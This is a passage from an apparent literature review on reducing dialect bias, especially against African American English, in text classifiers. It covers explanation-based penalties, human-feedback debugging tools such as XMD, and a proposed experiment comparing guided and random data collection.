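Newer work has extended these penalties to other languages and reduced the need for human lists, but the gains are modest. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to match human rationales in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The best versions raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.84 in English and from 0.83 to 0.85 in Hinglish. The paper applied the penalty only to posts labelled harmful, so the penalty gave the classifier no direct guidance about harmless posts, where false positives occur. It didn't report error rates by dialect.

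Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, use a method that automatically penalises the quarter of tokens in each text with the largest attribution scores, pushing those scores towards zero. They trained on film, product and hotel reviews and tested on tweets. F1 fell by 0.244 from reviews to tweets, compared with 0.261 with randomly chosen tokens and 0.238 to 0.264 for four rival methods. The differences between the leading methods were not statistically significant, and F1 on tweets was still only about 0.71.

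Penalising a classifier for relying on slang is risky for dialect. Harkare and colleagues count it as a success that their classifier relies less on slang, but in "this song slaps" the slang is the only sign of the opinion. A classifier that misreads "slaps" could learn to ignore the word instead of learning what it means. They also found that a shift in token scores between two kinds of text did not predict how badly a classifier would do on the new kind, with correlations of 0.21, 0.04 and 0.007 for three versions of the measure. A developer therefore can't use such a shift to decide which dialect needs new data, and has to label some posts in each.

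New training text may help more, though the evidence on AAE is thin. Dorn and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with Latimer, a model tuned on diverse community texts, and concluded that such tuning makes a model fairer on tweets with many AAE features. For false reports of joy, the difference was small. GPT-4o-mini made this error 1.6 times as often on tweets with few AAE features as on tweets with many, compared with 1.5 times for Latimer. The two models may also differ in ways other than this tuning.

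If a developer can't retrain a language model, the prompt is the easiest thing to change. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that adding examples to the prompt raised its measure of preference for AAE continuations by 5 to 10 points, while activation steering raised it by 18 to 24. But steering requires access to the model's internals, and neither figure measures label accuracy.

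A repair for AAE may not suit another dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on prompts in five dialects of English. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than standard ones, while the gaps for Indian English were close to zero. Typing errors of a similar size did not explain the pattern. A developer who assumed that all dialects had the same problem would collect unnecessary data for some of them.

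### What human feedback has achieved

In explanation-based debugging, people look at a model's explanations and say what is wrong with them, and a developer uses their answers to update the model. The feedback can change the training data, the training process or, in simple models, the weights themselves. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found 15 such studies. Most reported improvements, but all used English data, and five relied on one old collection of newsgroup posts, whose spurious cues are easy to find. The researchers note that simple preprocessing, such as removing punctuation, could have fixed some problems. They found no wide use of the approach outside research.

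*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) provides a point-and-click tool for this process. A user can review posts one at a time or go through a list of words ranked by their average token scores. Clicking "remove" sets a word's target score to 0, and clicking "add" sets it to 1. The tool then retrains the model with a penalty like Liu and Avci's.

Feedback on single texts raised the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on film-review sentences from 82.0% to 94.5% on another set of film reviews, and from 89.0% to as much as 94.4% on restaurant reviews. Feedback on a list of group names had much less consistent effects on hate speech detection. Accuracy on Gab posts started at 64.5% and ended between 59.3% and 67.9%, depending on the form of the penalty and which posts it covered.

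Lee and colleagues simulated user feedback with existing rationales and a ready-made list of group names, so their results show what accurate feedback could achieve. Real users make mistakes and disagree. The single-post view also shows only posts where the classifier's label matched the annotators' label, so an AAE speaker would see a harmless post that the classifier flagged only if annotators had also wrongly labelled it toxic.

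### Guided collection or random sampling

Nobody seems to have tested whether posts chosen with the help of token scores repair a dialect problem better than random dialect posts that cost the same to label. The nearest comparisons are two studies cited by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, neither of them about dialect. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) gave people equal time to correct explanations or label examples, and Yao and colleagues (2021) measured the time each approach needed for the same improvement.

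In XMD's timing test, two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text with the tool and 110 seconds without it. They were judging the importance of words in both cases, so the test doesn't show how much longer this takes than labeling alone. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, cite a study in which marking the reasons took annotators twice as long as giving only a label. At that rate, annotating 500 posts with rationales takes as long as labeling 1,000 posts without them.

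If a cue occurs in 1% of dialect posts, 1,000 random posts will contain only about ten examples, while a search for the cue can find hundreds. But people can search only for cues they already suspect, and the students who looked for planted cues in film reviews missed many. A random sample may include cues that nobody thought to search for.

In a fair test, researchers would give two teams the same number of paid hours. One team would label random AAE posts, and the other would spend part of its time studying token scores and the rest labeling posts that contain the suspected cues. Each team would retrain the same classifier several times. AAE speakers would then label a new random sample with at least several hundred harmless posts, and the researchers would compare the two teams' classifiers on false positives and missed abuse.
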